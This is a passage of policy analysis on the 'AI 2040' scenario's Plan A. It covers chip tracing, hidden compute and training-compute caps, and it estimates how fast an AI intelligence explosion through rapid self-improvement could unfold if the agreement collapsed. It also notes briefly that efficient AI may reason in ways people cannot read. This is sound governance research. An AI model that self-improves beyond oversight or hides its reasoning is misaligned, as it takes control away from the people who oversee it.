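*AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends letting computing power grow. In its preferred future, Plan A, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would trace about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centers that both could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

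A much better architecture would threaten that estimate. Suppose a country had 8% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 and hid 1.5% of its share, or about 19,000. At 40% utilisation, these would take about two years to repeat the largest known training run, but 43 minutes to perform the 2 × 10²² FLOP that Byrnes thinks his method needs. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once academic hardware could train dangerous AI, countries that don't trust each other could no longer make a verifiable agreement.

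Another danger is that the plan's growing stock of chips would speed up an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid self-improvement by AI, if the agreement collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the agreement held software back. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make the explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033 (5² = 25 times as fast) and about 14 hours if it collapsed in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times as fast).

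One commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubted these times because some work has to happen in sequence. If an experiment takes a week, adding chips won't produce its result sooner. That is a good reason to doubt the 14 hours, but the explosion could still be much faster than without the extra chips.

Unused algorithms would accumulate too. Companies would have to publish new algorithms, but an international body could forbid their use, so a country that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once. To deter this, Plan A would let the United States and China destroy each other's data centers. Forethought doubts that either would do so quickly, because both would lose their data centers and much of their economies.

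Forethought leans towards stopping the construction of chip factories and new computing capacity first, then improving AI slowly through software. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, whereas destroying valuable chips would be very difficult. But software leaks more easily to secret projects, and more efficient AI systems may reason in ways that people can't read. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer.

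### A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP or a path to 10³²

A separate proposal for an international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth the size of the largest known run. According to Forethought, AI 2040 would instead let the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035, while slowing progress in algorithms. That is a millionfold increase, or about 4.6-fold a year.

When an architecture's gain grows with compute, the low cap is more effective and the growing path is harder to control. The table compares an architecture that always has a twofold gain with one whose gain is twofold at 10²⁰ FLOP and grows with compute as C^0.33.

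| Largest permitted run | Constant gain | Growing gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2-fold | 40-fold |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2-fold | 190-fold |
| 10³² FLOP | 2-fold | 18,000-fold |

The last figure extends the curve far beyond any experiment, and the gain might level off much earlier. But the table shows why holding algorithms back becomes harder as compute grows. The advantage gets larger, so researchers are less likely to miss it.

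A cap on compute also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could match the abilities of today's largest known run within the 10²⁴ cap after 5.7 years. If efficiency at fixed compute doubles only every 13 months, as Forethought calculates, they would need 9.7 years. That slower rate includes the one-time gain from the transformer, so the cap might remain effective for longer without another discovery of that size.

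The cap would affect Greenblatt's and Byrnes's forecasts differently. If an early version of the new method needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1,000 times Byrnes's figure for the finished one, it would be 20 times over the limit, while Byrnes's finished method would be 50 times under it. A government worried about Byrnes's forecast would therefore have to restrict research as well as compute, as the proposal does. Forethought thinks scale-dependent gains weaken the case for restricting research, but its argument applies only to methods that need large runs, and Byrnes's would work on a few chips.

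According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, AI 2040 would make research public, and transparency is one of its main aims. In the LessWrong discussion of that piece, one participant defended the plan's forecast by arguing that new architectures rarely bring huge improvements at compute far below frontier scale. Past architectures support that view, but if a new one did bring such an improvement, publication would give a secret project immediate access to it.
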